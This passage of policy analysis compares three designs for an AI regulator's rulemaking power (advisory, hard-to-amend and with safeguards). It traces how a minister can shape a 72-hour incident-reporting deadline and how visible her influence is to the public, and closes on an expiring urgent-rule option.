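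| Stage | Advice only | Hard-to-amend proposal | Proposal with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the subject | The minister can tell staff to work on something else. The public may notice nothing. | She has more reason to keep the subject off the work plan. The public may notice nothing. | She can ask for a different priority. The public sees the request and the plan. |
| Drafting | She has little reason to intervene unless the advice would embarrass her. | Her officials press for a week in private. The public sees only the final draft. | Her officials can argue for a week. The public reads their comments when the draft appears. |
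| Decision | She chooses a week. The public sees both numbers if the regulator publishes its advice. | She signs a draft that already says a week. The public sees complete agreement. | She accepts the draft, returns it or goes to parliament. The public sees both numbers and her reasons. |
| Afterwards | She can replace the head or cut the budget. | She can do the same. | She has to wait for the term or budget period to end, and needs the committee's agreement on a new head. |

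The hard-to-amend design hides the most, because the regulator's proposals are always adopted and nobody outside can tell that the minister chose the number. The advisory design makes the disagreement easier to see if the regulator can publish, but it gives the regulator no power to get the 72-hour deadline adopted.

With the safeguards, the minister's involvement might improve the rule. Suppose an official writes during drafting that small companies can't investigate an incident properly in three days. The regulator agrees and proposes a short notice within 72 hours and a full report within two weeks. Readers can see where the change came from and why. If the regulator had refused and the minister had still wanted a one-week deadline, she could have asked parliament for it and might have won, but voters would have known that the choice was hers.

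The minister could still phone the regulator's head privately, or the staff might guess what she wanted and never propose 72 hours. The safeguards would also be too slow if a newly released model were already causing harm, because they involve three months of consultation, 60 days for the minister and a possible vote in parliament. Lawmakers could let the regulator issue an urgent rule immediately and have it expire after three months unless the minister or parliament renewed it. That would give the regulator full rule-making power for a short period, when companies and ministers would be watching it most closely.
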